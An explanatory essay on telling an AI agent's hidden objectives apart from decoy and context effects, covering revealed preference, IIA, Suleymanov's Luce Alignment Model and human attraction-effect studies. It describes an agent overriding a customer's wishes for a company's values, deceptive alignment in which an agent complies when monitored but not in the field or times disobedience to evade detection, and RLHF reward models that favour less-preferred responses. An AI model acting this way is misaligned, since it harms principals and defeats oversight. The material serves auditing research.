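# Telling hidden objectives apart from ordinary context effects in AI agent choices

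## What could explain a choice that changes when an option is added or removed?

AI agents, which are programs usually built on a language model, can make choices for people, such as which flight to book, which supplier to use, or which applicant to hire. The person often cannot see how the agent chose, so economists have begun to apply an old method, revealed preference, which infers what someone wants from what they pick. This inference is harder when adding a third option changes the choice between the first two, even if hardly anyone picks the third. Psychologists have documented this pattern in people since the 1970s. In an AI agent, it might come from an aim of the agent's own that the person never asked for, or only from how the options compare with one another.

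### A hiring decision

An employer asks an agent to hire a nurse. The job requires clinical decision-making and patient care, which the employer says are equally important. Candidate X has 6 years of experience in clinical decision-making and 3 in patient care, while Candidate Y has 3 and 6. By these criteria the candidates are equally qualified, and the agent picks each one 500 times in 1,000 runs of the same request.

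Then candidate Z applies, with 2 years of clinical decision-making and 5 of patient care. Z is worse than Y on both skills, so there is no reason to hire Z while Y is available. Over the next thousand runs, the agent picks Y 600 times, X 360 times and Z 40 times, even though X, Y and the job haven't changed.

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, presented these same three candidates to language models acting as recruiters. The counts above are round figures for illustration. The principal is the person on whose behalf the agent chooses, here the employer. A menu is the set of options offered on one occasion, so {X, Y} and {X, Y, Z} are different menus. A choice probability is how often the agent picks an option when given the same menu many times. For Y, it is 0.50 on the short menu and 0.60 on the long one. The term "second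 objective" needs a more careful definition, which comes further down.

Choice probabilities take repetition to measure, because the same chooser can pick differently each time. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviews experiments in which people chose twice between the same two gambles, of roughly equal expected value, and switched in about a quarter of the pairs. With a language model, a researcher can sometimes skip the repetition. Valkanova and Yordanov read GPT-3.5's probability for each answer from the model's output. GPT-4 did not provide those probabilities, so they drew 100 answers for each of the six orders in which three candidates can appear, 600 in all. With 100 runs on each menu, chance alone would produce a gap of seven points or more about one time in three, and a move from 50 to 60 could easily be luck.

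### Ratios and shares

Whether Y's gain is strange depends on what an unremarkable chooser would do. The usual benchmark is the Luce rule, after the psychologist Duncan Luce, and it is the one that Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, applies to AI agents. Every option has a positive value, and the chance of picking it is its value divided by the total value of the menu:

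p(x, S) = u(x) / (sum of u(y) over every y in the menu S)

If X and Y each have a value of 2, each has a probability of 2/4, or 0.50, on the short menu. Adding Z with a value of 1 raises the total to 5, and the probabilities become 0.40 for X, 0.40 for Y and 0.20 for Z. X and Y are both less likely to be chosen, but the odds between them are still one to one.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) means that the ratio of two options' choice probabilities stays the same whatever else is on the menu. When every option has some chance of being chosen, IIA is equivalent to the Luce rule. Luce thought of his axiom as a "canon of probabilistic rationality". Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, make that phrase precise by proving that a chooser satisfies the axiom exactly when it picks only among the options that are best by a single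 preference and breaks ties among them consistently. A ratio that changes with the menu looks suspicious largely because one fixed preference with consistent tie-breaking could not have produced it.

Regularity is a weaker condition that requires only that adding an option never raises the choice probability of an existing one. Z's picks may all come from X, as long as Y's choice probability does not rise above 0.50.

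Any violation of regularity also violates IIA. Under IIA, adding Z leaves the ratio between the probabilities of X and Y unchanged, so the two must rise or fall together. They cannot both rise, because they summed to 1 before Z was added, and any probability given to Z must reduce both by the same factor. In the Luce example, Z has a probability of 0.20, and X and Y each fall to 0.80 of their original probability. An agent that picks Y more often after Z is added must therefore have changed the ratio.

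Choices can violate IIA without violating regularity. The standard example is Gerard Debreu's 1960 objection to Luce, which Blavatskyy (2023) recounts. A traveller chooses between a car and a blue bus, and then a red bus is added that is otherwise identical to the blue one. The car keeps its share, and the blue bus loses half of its own. For the hiring agent, suppose the added candidate is W, who has the same 3 and 6 years as Y. X stays at 0.50, while Y and W get 0.25 each. The ratio of X's share to Y's rises from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA. Regularity still holds because no existing candidate's share has increased.

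| Menu | X | Y | Newcomer | X to Y | IIA | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y only | 0.50 | 0.50 | none | 1 to 1 | | |
| Z joins, agent follows the Luce rule | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 to 1 | holds | holds |
| W joins, a copy of Y | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 to 1 | fails | holds |
| Z joins and Y gains | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 3 to 5 | fails | fails |

Authors use the name IIA for different conditions. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, define it by constant ratios and state the one-way relation just described. Rieskamp and colleagues write that neither principle implies the other, which is compatible with that relation because their version of IIA is equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity, a condition on choices between pairs. It requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the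 time, A must beat C at a rate no lower than the larger of those two. Valkanova and Yordanov describe IIA as requiring that adding irrelevant options not change how often an existing option is chosen. Taken literally, that is stricter than constant ratios, since even a Luce chooser picks X less often once an option Z with some appeal is added.

### What counts as a second objective

A second objective is a stable aim of the agent's own that differs from the principal's and affects the agent's choices. It is hidden if the agent does not disclose it. The hiring agent would have a second objective if it favoured applicants from a particular hospital group whatever the employer wanted.

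The aim can come from training or from a third party's instructions. In *Of Models and Tin Men* (2023), a study of conflicts of interest in language-model agents, an agent chose a film for a customer while also having been given a company's values. When the company was OpenAI, the agent picked the film that suited the company's values over the customer's preference in all 480 completions. In one explanation, which the researchers drew at random, the agent openly acknowledged that it was overriding what the customer wanted, so this second objective was not hidden.

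The word "stable" excludes slips, such as hiring Z once in a thousand runs, and noise, such as wavering between X and Y with no pattern. People's choices are noisy too. In one study that Rieskamp and colleagues describe, 53 participants made the same hundred choices in five sessions, and none was fully consistent between the first two sessions.

Misreadings are harder to tell apart from hidden objectives, because they can persist. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) model an agent that ranks options by one fixed preference but applies the ranking to its own interpretation of the menu, which may leave out options or include ones that nobody offered. In their example, a reader asks for the most interesting paper on political polarisation from the economics literature. The agent interprets "economics literature" too broadly and recommends an article from a political science journal, which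 it could do even if it shared the reader's taste in papers entirely. The hiring agent might likewise take "clinical decision-making" to cover only emergency work and discount X on every run. A clearer job description ought to fix this systematic error in carrying out the employer's wishes, but it would not remove a motive to favour a hospital group.

Habits need a similar test. An agent that always favours the first candidate listed is consistent, but if X and Y swap places, it picks the other candidate, so it isn't trying to get either one hired. Evidence of an aim would be the same trade-offs appearing across different decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, look for something close to this. They ask a model how likely it thinks various outcomes are and what it would choose, then fit the costs that best account for its choices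 to check whether its behaviour is consistently goal-directed. That goal could still be the employer's, since a faithful agent should show the same consistency.

### The rival explanations

At least six things could move the split between X and Y when another candidate arrives.

- The agent has a second objective that it follows on some runs and not on others, and the newcomer draws unequally on the two kinds of run.
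- The newcomer changes how the others look by comparison, either as a decoy (Z is plainly worse than Y, which flatters Y) or by turning one of them into the middle option, known as the compromise effect.
- The agent leans towards a position in the list or a label such as "A", and a third name changes who occupies it.
- The agent has limited attention and weighs only some of the candidates or some of their skills, and a longer menu changes which.
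- The menu carries information: a shortlist with two people strong in patient care may suggest that the ward is short of patient care, and an agent doing its best for the employer would then lean towards Y.
- The records pool several employers with different tastes, and the agent serves each of them faithfully.

These explanations can operate together, and some are very hard to distinguish using counts alone. Suppose that half the employers in a pooled record want clinical skill above all and get X, while the other half want patient care and get Y or its copy, W, at random. The shares of X, Y and W are then 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The shares would be the same if a single employer wanted clinical skill and the agent obeyed on half its runs but followed its own preference for patient care on the rest. Suleymanov's model of an agent with its own aims has the same mathematical form as a mixed logit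 with two types, a standard economic model of a population in which people want different things.

### What a wrong verdict costs

An auditor can wrongly accuse an agent that is merely sensitive to context, or clear one that has a hidden objective. How often an accusation is false depends on how common the ordinary causes of a shift are. Suppose 2 agents in 100 have a hidden objective and both change their choice when an option is added or removed, while half of the other 98 do so for ordinary reasons. An auditor who treats every shift as proof would accuse 51 agents, only 2 of which have a hidden objective.

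A context effect can also be mistaken for something as serious as gender discrimination. Valkanova and Yordanov warn that decoy effects might give this impression. In their experiments, GPT-3.5 responded to a decoy mainly when the decoy and the better candidate had the same gender. If more men apply, more men will happen to have a slightly weaker man beside them on the list, and the hiring record can look like a preference for men. A developer might then look for a prejudice when the problem to fix is how the model handles dominated candidates.

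An agent with no hidden motive can still choose unfairly. In the same experiments, a male decoy lowered a better-qualified woman's chances in two of the six occupations. An applicant who understood the effect could also submit a fake, inferior CV to improve the real one's chances. A context-sensitive agent therefore needs fixing, but not in the same way as an agent with its own agenda. If the fault lies in how it interprets the menu, Kops and Tsakas would train it to interpret better. That training might only help an agent with a second objective pursue that objective with better information.

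Excusing such an agent can do little harm at first, which is part of the danger. Suleymanov separates alignment, meaning how closely the agent's preferences match the principal's, from compliance, meaning how often it defers to the principal regardless of its own preferences. An agent that wants what its employer wants will make the same hires as one that wants the opposite but always defers. If compliance falls to 90 per cent, the first agent's hires stay the same, but the second makes one hire in ten according to its own opposite preferences. Steady ratios aren't reassuring either, since an agent that ignored its employer and followed a single aim of its own would satisfy IIA perfectly.

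## Why would a second objective make choices depend on the menu?

The ratio of X choices to Y choices can stay the same across menus when an agent follows a single objective, but it changes when the agent follows its employer's preferences on some runs and its own on others. Suleymanov's Luce Alignment Model, proposed in March 2026, describes such an agent and lets an analyst infer both objectives from how the ratio changes.

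### How a newcomer tilts the remaining choices

The principal has a set of values u, one for each option, and the agent has values v of its own. On each run the agent picks as the principal would with probability α, using the Luce rule with u. Otherwise it uses the Luce rule with v:

p(x, S) = α · u(x)/u(S) + (1 − α) · v(x)/v(S)

Here u(S) and v(S) are the sums of u and v over all the options on the menu S. The number α measures compliance, and alignment is how closely u and v resemble each other. Such an agent is a fixed mixture, meaning it follows one of several objectives at random, with probabilities that do not depend on the menu.

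Suppose the employer now cares more about clinical decision-making than about patient care, so that X has a value of 3 and Y a value of 1. The agent leans towards a hospital group where Y used to work, so its own values are 1 for X and 3 for Y. It follows the employer's values half the time and its own the other half. In 1,000 runs it picks each candidate 500 times, so it appears indifferent between them.

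Then Q, who currently works for the hospital group, applies. Q has a value of 1 to the employer and 16 on the agent's own scale.

| Runs | X | Y | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Q, agent follows the employer | 375 | 125 | |
| Before Q, agent follows its own values | 125 | 375 | |
| **Before Q, all runs** | **500** | **500** | |
| With Q, agent follows the employer | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| With Q, agent follows its own values | 25 | 75 | 400 |
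| **With Q, all runs** | **325** | **175** | **500** |

Within each kind of run, the odds between X and Y are unchanged, at three to one for X when the agent complies and three to one for Y when it follows its own values. But the agent picks Q in 400 of the 500 runs in which it follows its own values and in only 100 of the compliant runs. Four in five of the runs that still end with X or Y are therefore compliant, so X now leads Y by almost two to one. Adding an option favoured under one objective has shifted the remaining choices towards the other.

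This tilt could easily mislead an auditor, because Y's share falls relative to X's even though the agent's own values favour Y over X. Someone who looked only at the split between X and Y might conclude that the agent was biased against the hospital group.

The ratio between X and Y can change only if the two objectives give different odds between X and Y and the agent chooses Q in a larger fraction of one objective's runs than of the other's. If Q had a value of 1 on both scales, the agent would choose it in a fifth of each kind of run and would still choose X and Y equally often. Suleymanov's Proposition 1 shows more generally that the agent's choices satisfy IIA exactly when α is 0 or 1, or when v is a multiple of u. When α is 0 or 1, there is only one kind of run, and when v is a multiple of u, the two kinds are indistinguishable.

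In every other case, the odds between some pair must shift, as long as there are at least three options. On a menu of three, the shares under u add up to 1, and so do the shares under v, so u and v can't differ on only one option. If they differ on X and Q but agree on Y, they give different odds between X and Y, and Q's share is different under each, so adding Q shifts those odds. If they differ on all three options, at least one pair has different odds under u and v, and adding the third option shifts that pair's odds.

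### Working back to the agent's compliance

In what Suleymanov calls the laboratory setting, the analyst knows the agent's choice probabilities, p, and the principal's, q, on the same menus. The principal's probabilities give u directly, because under the Luce rule the odds between two options are the ratio of their values. Finding α takes two more quantities. Let S and T be any two menus that both contain x and y.

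own instability = p(x,S)·p(y,T) − p(y,S)·p(x,T)

composite instability = p(x,S)·q(y,T) + q(x,S)·p(y,T) − p(y,S)·q(x,T) − q(y,S)·p(x,T)

Own instability is zero when the agent's odds between x and y are the same on both menus, and it moves away from zero as the odds on one menu become a worse predictor of the odds on the other. Composite instability is the sum of two errors, one from using the agent's odds on S to predict the principal's odds on T, and one from using the principal's odds on S to predict the agent's odds on T.

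Each p is a blend of the principal's choices, with weight α, and the choices the agent would make by its own values, with weight 1 − α. When the analyst multiplies out own instability, the terms that pair the principal's choices with each other cancel, because a Luce chooser's odds never change. The terms that pair the agent's own-value choices with each other cancel for the same reason. What remains is a cross term between the two objectives, multiplied by α(1 − α). Composite instability leaves the same cross term, but each of its products contains the agent's probabilities once instead of twice, so the multiplier is only (1 − α). Dividing one by the other gives

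α = own instability / composite instability

Suleymanov's first example has three options and these choice probabilities:

| Menu | Agent picks x, y, z | Principal picks x, y, z |
|---|---|---|
| {x, y, z} | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 |
| {x, y} | 7/15, 8/15, – | 3/5, 2/5, – |
| {x, z} | 1/2, –, 1/2 | 3/4, –, 1/4 |
| {y, z} | –, 8/15, 7/15 | –, 2/3, 1/3 |

If we set the value of x at 1, the principal's row for the full menu gives u = 1, 2/3, 1/3. With S as the full menu and T as {x, y}, the agent's own instability is (1/3)(8/15) − (1/3)(7/15) = 1/45. Composite instability is (1/3)(2/5) + (1/2)(8/15) − (1/3)(3/5) − (1/3)(7/15) = 2/45. The ratio of the first to the second is 1/2, so the agent complies half the time.

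On the full menu, each of the agent's choice probabilities is the average of the principal's probability and the one the agent's own objective would produce. Solving for the latter by subtraction gives 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so v = 1, 2, 3. The agent's own ranking is the reverse of the principal's, yet its choices on the full menu look like those of an agent with no preference.

Not every pair would have shown that choices depend on the menu. When y is added to x and z, it takes a third of the runs from each objective, so the agent's odds between x and z stay even and both instabilities are zero.

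Any pair that does work must give the same α. This is one of Suleymanov's five axioms. A set of choice probabilities satisfies all five exactly when some u, v and α could have generated it. Positivity requires every option to have some chance of being picked, and another axiom requires the principal to satisfy IIA. Proportionality requires the two instabilities to have the same ratio throughout. Bounded instability requires them to have the same sign and the agent's own to be smaller, which keeps α between 0 and 1. Bounded divergence requires the agent to pick each option more than α times as often as the principal does, since otherwise the subtraction would leave a probability of zero or less. Together these conditions guarantee that the agent's own values follow the Luce rule, so no separate axiom is needed for that.

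All this assumes that the choice probabilities are known exactly, but in practice they have to be estimated from counts. With 1,000 runs on each menu, the estimate of own instability in this example would typically be off by about 0.017, when the true value is only 0.022. More runs of the agent would easily reduce that error. Getting enough data on the principal is harder, because nobody can ask an employer to fill the same post thousands of times.

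### When only the agent's choices are on record

Once an agent is in use, there may be no record of what the principal would have chosen. Suleymanov calls this the field setting and shows that, with at least four options, the agent's choices alone are usually enough to recover both sets of values. The exceptions are exact coincidences that make up a negligible part of all possible values.

The method sets the principal's value for x to 1 and treats the principal's value for y as an unknown, k. For each menu S that contains x and y, the analyst computes the difference k·p(x,S) − p(y,S). If k is correct, the principal's part of the mixture cancels, because the principal picks y exactly k times as often as x on every such menu. The remaining part comes from the agent's own values and is inversely proportional to v(S), so the reciprocal of the difference is proportional to v(S).

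The total for {x, y, z, t} plus the total for {x, y} must equal the total for {x, y, z} plus the total for {x, y, t}, since both sums count x and y twice and z and t once. This condition gives a cubic equation in k. The agent's own value for y solves it too, because the argument also holds with the two objectives exchanged. But a cubic can have three solutions, so one may be spurious.

In Suleymanov's second example, the true values are u = 1, 2, 4, 5 and v = 1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, with α = 0.75. The equation for y has the solutions 2, 0.8 and roughly 1.34. If 2 and 0.8 are the true pair, α must be 0.75 or 0.25. Pairing 2 with 1.34 would make α 0.41 or 0.59, and pairing 0.8 with 1.34 would make α negative or greater than 1, which is impossible. The analyst then repeats this for z and t, and only 0.75 and 0.25 work for all three options. The same check shows that 2 belongs with 4 and 5, not with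 0.4 or 0.2. This matching fails if α is one half, because both objectives then have the same weight.

The choice data can't show which objective belongs to the agent and which to the principal. Suppose an agent's own objective is v, and it complies three-quarters of the time with a principal whose objective is u. It makes the same choices as an agent whose own objective is u and who complies a quarter of the time with a principal whose objective is v. The analyst can still measure how far apart the two objectives are, but needs other evidence of what the principal wants before calling either one the agent's.

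Suleymanov also proposes comparing α between the laboratory and the field. A sophisticated agent might comply in a monitored laboratory but return to its own preferences in the field, which is known as deceptive alignment. The drop in α would measure this change. The laboratory could also help with the naming problem if the u and v found there also appeared in the field. But the comparison depends on how closely the two settings match. If the laboratory tests one employer and the field records pool many, differences among the employers could look like a loss of compliance.

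### The same pattern without an aim of the agent's own

The formula for α assumes that the principal obeys the Luce rule, and people often don't. Suppose that adding the inferior Z shifts the employer's choices just as it shifted the hiring agent's, from an even split between X and Y to 60 per cent for Y and 36 per cent for X. An agent that copied this employer perfectly would violate IIA even though it had no aim of its own.

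In the laboratory, an analyst could see that the employer's ratios shift too and exclude the case, because the model requires the principal to satisfy IIA. Without that check, the analyst would calculate own instability as (0.36)(0.50) − (0.60)(0.50) = −0.12. Since the agent and the employer have identical probabilities, composite instability is twice that, −0.24, and the formula gives α = 1/2. The result would be the same for a perfect copy of any principal whose ratios shift, so a completely faithful agent would appear to disobey on half of its runs. The analyst could still notice the problem at the subtraction step, because the agent's supposed own choices would come out identical to the employer's. In the field, there would be no employer's choices to compare them with.

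Developers have a reason to build agents that copy people closely. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares an agent given a subject's 13 past choices with one given the subject's written instructions. The agent given past choices did better overall on new problems, and its advantage seemed larger for subjects whose choices departed further from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Those departures need not involve decoys, but an agent that learns people's inconsistencies from their choices could presumably learn the decoy effect too.

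Written instructions can also make choices depend on the menu. In an example from the same work, a traveller asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have liked to avoid but never ruled out. An agent that always took the request literally would be consistent. If it took the request literally on half its runs and allowed for the layover on the rest, it would be a fixed mixture of two readings, and a new flight could shift its choices just as Q did. The values v would then represent a second interpretation of what the traveller wants.

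An agent with one fixed preference can also switch. Suppose it prefers Y to X but overlooks Y until Z is added to the menu. It picks X before Z is added and Y afterward. Kops and Tsakas require only that whatever the agent believes is on a menu, it still believes is there when the menu grows. Under their assumptions, this switch is evidence that the agent prefers Y to X.

### Many users, one agent

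Training on many people's preferences is a more general source of mixtures. Developers commonly tune language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick their favourite among several responses, a reward model learns from these picks to score responses, and the language model learns to produce high-scoring responses.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, imagine a population in which half the people love dogs and half love cats. Asked whether "dog" or "cat" is the better guess at their favourite pet, they split evenly. If "feline" is added, the cat lovers divide between "cat" and "feline" and "dog" keeps its half, just as X did when W, a copy of Y, applied. The Luce rule would give each word a third, so "dog" would lose support even though nobody's preference between dogs and cats had changed.

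Nobody in this population has changed their mind. In the Luce Alignment Model, u represents the dog lovers' values, v represents the cat lovers' values, and α is the proportion of dog lovers. (The model needs every value to be positive, so a dog lover would have to pick "cat" once in a while.) An agent that reproduced how often people give each answer would violate IIA in the same way. Language models start out as something like this agent. Xu and colleagues describe a model trained to imitate web text as "an agglomeration of behaviors".

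RLHF can turn this harmless pattern into misalignment. The usual reward model assumes the Luce rule. Suppose 60 per cent of people like one type of response, 40 per cent like another, and each question comes with two responses of the popular type and one of the other. If the majority splits evenly, each popular response gets 30 per cent of the picks and the other response gets 40, so the reward model learns to score the less popular type highest. With one response of each type, the popular one gets 60 per cent of the picks and the reward model learns to score it highest.

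Xu and colleagues produced this reversal with real language models. They had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answer whether Oppenheimer had won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 also stood in for the human judges, and it chose GPT-4's informative answers over GPT-3.5's concise ones about 70 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on pairs of answers identified the preferred one in around 70 per cent of tests. When each training question had three answers from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, accuracy fell below 50 per cent. Pairs are the most common format, so ordinary RLHF mostly avoids this failure.

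An agent trained on the faulty scores could consistently favour what most people like less while its own choice ratios stayed steady. The shifting ratios would be in the users' choices, not the agent's, so an audit that looked only for IIA violations by the agent would miss the misalignment.

An extra option in training can reverse which response wins. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of five users, three of whom prefer blue to red and two red to blue. Training on those two colours favours blue. Green is then added, which the three rank last and the two rank between red and blue. Standard RLHF in effect ranks responses by how many head-to-head comparisons they win, and across the five users red wins seven, blue six and green two. The trained model therefore switches to red, although every user still ranks red and blue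 as before.

This example concerns a different IIA from social choice theory, under which a group's choice between two options should depend only on how its members rank those two. Also, the third option appears in the training data rather than on the agent's menu. Once trained, the agent could keep choosing red over blue whether or not green was available.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that having many near-copies of the same response in a training set can significantly change the scores from standard RLHF. They propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others. They also consider a population of two people who each follow the Luce rule and answer equally often. This is the Luce Alignment Model with α = 1/2, except that both sets of values belong to users.

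For such a population, Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average of the two people's rewards from choices between two responses, even with unlimited data. Suppose the first response is chosen 70 per cent of the time. Both people might choose it 70 per cent of the time, or one might choose it almost always and the other 40 per cent of the time. The average strength of preference is very different in these two cases, but both produce the same 70 per cent. Menus of several sizes, like those in Suleymanov's field method, can distinguish the two cases, but they can't show whether one of the two sets of values belongs to the agent.

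### When the chance of complying depends on the menu

Under either objective alone, adding an option cannot make the agent choose an existing option more often. A mixture of the two objectives with a fixed α therefore could not have raised Y from 0.50 to 0.60 when Z applied. The rise is possible if Z's arrival changes how often the agent complies.

*Dual Random Utility Maximisation* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2016) analyses a chooser with two rankings who follows one with some probability and the other the rest of the time. The chooser could be a shopper who is sometimes in a hurry, a household in which either partner may do the shopping, or a population with two types of people. If the probability is fixed, regularity holds. If it can vary with the menu, the same two rankings can reproduce the attraction, compromise and similarity effects.

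For instance, suppose one ranking puts Y above X, the other puts X above Y, and both put Z last. If adding Z raises the chance of following the ranking that favours Y from 0.50 to 0.60, the probability of choosing Y rises by the same amount, even though the agent never picks Z. The model still rules out some patterns. For example, an option that is never chosen from a small menu can't be chosen when the menu grows. But the chance of following each ranking can take any value between 0 and 1 on each menu, so the model can fit a shift of almost any size between X and Y. Fitting such a shift is therefore weak evidence that a second objective exists.

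*Behavioral Influence* (Chambers, Cuhadaroglu and Masatlioglu, 2019) lets the mixture vary in a more disciplined way, by modelling two people who affect each other's choices. Each person's weight for an option is their own value for it plus the strength of the influence times the other person's probability of choosing it. In the paper's example, Dan's own values are 0.1 for the BBC, 0.3 for The Conversation and 0.6 for the Daily Mail, but his colleague Bob, who prefers the BBC, influences him with a strength of 5. When only the BBC and the Daily Mail exist, Dan reads the BBC 71 per cent of the time. After The Conversation launches, he reads the BBC 60 per cent of the time and the Daily Mail 26 per cent.

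Dan's choices are a mixture of Bob's and his own, in proportions that depend on the menu. Bob's choices have a weight of 5/5.7 (about 88 per cent) on the short menu and 5/6 (about 83 per cent) on the long one, because the new site adds to the total of Dan's own values while Bob's influence stays at 5. The rule is specific enough that an analyst who sees both people's choices can recover all the values. If an agent deferred to its principal as Dan defers to Bob, its compliance would fall slightly with every option added, and a method that assumed a fixed α would be using the wrong model.

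Suleymanov's comparison of monitored and unmonitored settings allows for an agent whose compliance depends on its circumstances. An agent that could tell when someone was watching might also recognize when a menu would make disobedience hard to detect. It could follow the employer until a plausible candidate from the hospital group applied, and only then act on its own preference. Its choices might fail the axioms of the Luce Alignment Model because α had changed between menus, even though the second objective was real.

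## What do people do when an inferior or extreme option is added?

In some questionnaires, adding an inferior option has raised another option's share by more than 20 percentage points. In supermarket data the shift was about 1 point, and an experiment on a flight-booking site found no shift. The people in these studies were nearly always choosing for themselves, so they had no principal whose wishes they could neglect.

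### The first experiments

Before 1982, marketing researchers generally expected a new product to take customers from existing ones, especially from those it resembled. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, showed that a new product could instead lead more people to choose the one it resembled. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera films and television sets. Two numbers, such as a beer's price and quality rating, described each option.

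Each choice had two main options, each better than the other on one attribute. The third option, the decoy, was worse than one main option, the target, but beat the other, the competitor, on one attribute. In the nurse example, Z is the decoy, Y is the target and X is the competitor. The attraction effect occurs when adding the decoy increases the target's share of choices.

Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. The target's share was 56 per cent with the decoy and 53 per cent without it. The students had picked the decoy only about 2 per cent of the time. Of the 109 choices that switched between target and competitor, 63 per cent were for the target when the decoy was present. The effect is small, and it became only marginally significant when the researchers counted every choice of a decoy as a loss for the target.

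Huber and colleagues suspected that many students had repeated their earlier answers. Comparisons between different groups of students avoided this problem and showed larger effects. For example, one car's share was 44 per cent without a decoy and 66 per cent with one. This was one of many comparisons, as the study used four kinds of decoy and either main option could be the target. Even a modest gain was important because it would violate regularity, which Duncan Luce had described in 1977 as the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had yet contradicted.

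The earlier expectation came largely from the psychologist Amos Tversky, whose work in the 1970s demonstrated the similarity effect, in which an added option takes share mainly from the options most like it. In the nursing example, W took share mainly from Y, the option it copied. Huber and colleagues note that managers relied on the same idea when they made a new product as different as possible from the firm's existing ones. An added option that resembles Y can reduce Y's share if it is equally good, but increase Y's share if it is clearly worse.

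An added option can change the choice without being inferior. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, started with two brands, B and C, each better on one attribute. He then made C the middle option by adding a third brand, D, which was even better than C where C was strong and even worse where C was weak. Adding a brand at the other extreme instead made B the middle option. Brands tended to gain share when they became the middle option, which is called the compromise effect. The effect tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others.

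Simonson did not predict that C's share of all choices would necessarily rise, because D competes with C for some of the same buyers. Suppose B and C each start with 50 per cent, and adding D leaves B with 30 per cent, C with 45 and D with 25. C has lost 5 points, but it now leads B by three to two.

Researchers have also tested phantom decoys, which people can see but cannot choose. In a 1996 study of phantoms, Scott Highhouse described job candidates by an interview rating and a rating of how promotable they were. Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2022), in *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options*, cite phantom decoys as proof that a decoy can have an effect even when it is unavailable. They also mention a crowdfunding study in which sold-out early-bird offers affected which remaining offers people chose. If candidate Z withdrew but stayed on the employer's list, Z would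 be a phantom. Every choice would still go to X or Y, so if Y gained relative to X, Y's share of all choices would rise too.

### A famous example

The behavioural economist Dan Ariely made decoys famous with a subscription offer in his 2008 bestseller, *Predictably Irrational*. *Nieistotne alternatywy wyboru mają znaczenie* (2019), a Polish article on irrelevant alternatives, explains that the offer came from *The Economist*. Readers could buy web access alone or pay $125 for print and web together. A print-only subscription also cost $125, so there was no reason to choose it, and none of Ariely's students did. With print-only on the list, 84 per cent chose the combined subscription, compared with 32 per cent without it.

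The MBA students in this classroom demonstration were answering a question, not buying a magazine. A 2004 article by Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan had already reported the same test with 59 MBA students in two groups. The share choosing the combined subscription rose from 43 to 72 per cent.

*The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) repeated the test with far more people and found no effect. Among picnickers who answered the original question, 26 per cent chose the combined subscription without the print-only option and 23 per cent with it. When another group of picnickers could also decline to subscribe, the figures were 14 and 15 per cent. In a survey of 2,003 web users, adding the print-only option reduced the combined subscription's share from 25 to 21 per cent. This result is hard to interpret, because 18 per cent chose print-only, which suggests that many people had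 not read the question carefully. Ariely's example shows clearly what a decoy effect would look like, but it is poor evidence of the effect's usual size.

### Numbers, pictures and tastes

Frederick and colleagues suspected that the attraction effect depended on describing products by numbers. In one experiment, 507 people considered a 73 per cent chance of winning $197 and a 28 per cent chance of winning $516. For some of them, the researchers added a 23 per cent chance of winning $507, which is worse than the $516 gamble in both respects. When people read the chances as numbers, adding this gamble doubled the share who chose the $516 gamble from 14 to 28 per cent. When they saw the chances as the shaded part of a wheel, the share was 24 per cent without the added gamble and 26 per cent with it.

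The researchers found a similar contrast with televisions. Adding a poor-quality set raised the target's share from 33 to 57 per cent when a number described the picture quality, but lowered it from 53 to 35 per cent when people judged the quality from photographs. A larger repeat confirmed the gain with numbers but found no effect with photographs.

Letting people taste the options did not produce the effect either. In one study, people sampled cherry and grape Kool-Aid, a powdered soft drink, and some also sampled a watery version of the grape. The ordinary grape's share fell from 53 to 39 per cent when the watery version was added, whereas the effect would have raised it. Frederick and colleagues call such a loss for the target a repulsion effect, though this one fell just short of statistical significance. In a clearer case, adding a bottled water called Duck Fart Spring Water cut the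 share of Volvic, the other spring water, from 70 to 52 per cent.

Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of the five cases where people saw only numbers, and in two of the five where pictures or words accompanied the numbers. They found no such effect in 27 further studies, in most of which people tasted, touched or looked at the options.

Yang and Lynn (2014) found significant attraction effects in 12 per cent of the 91 scenarios they tested, according to *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments* (Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino, 2024). The rate was 24 per cent for purely numerical scenarios and 4 per cent for those with images or verbal descriptions. Chance alone would produce a rate close to that 4 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

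Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same year that the effect occurs only under certain conditions. As Rath and colleagues summarise it, the effect weakens if people already strongly prefer one of the main options, can't easily see that the decoy is inferior, differ in how much each attribute matters to them, or strongly like or dislike the decoy. This could explain some of the failures. For example, Frederick and colleagues offered people an apple, an orange and a mouldy orange, and someone who wants an apple is unlikely to switch because one of the oranges is mouldy.

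The reply does not explain every failure. Trendl and colleagues (2021) had people choose among films and found an effect of almost exactly zero, even though their study met all of these conditions, according to Rath and colleagues.

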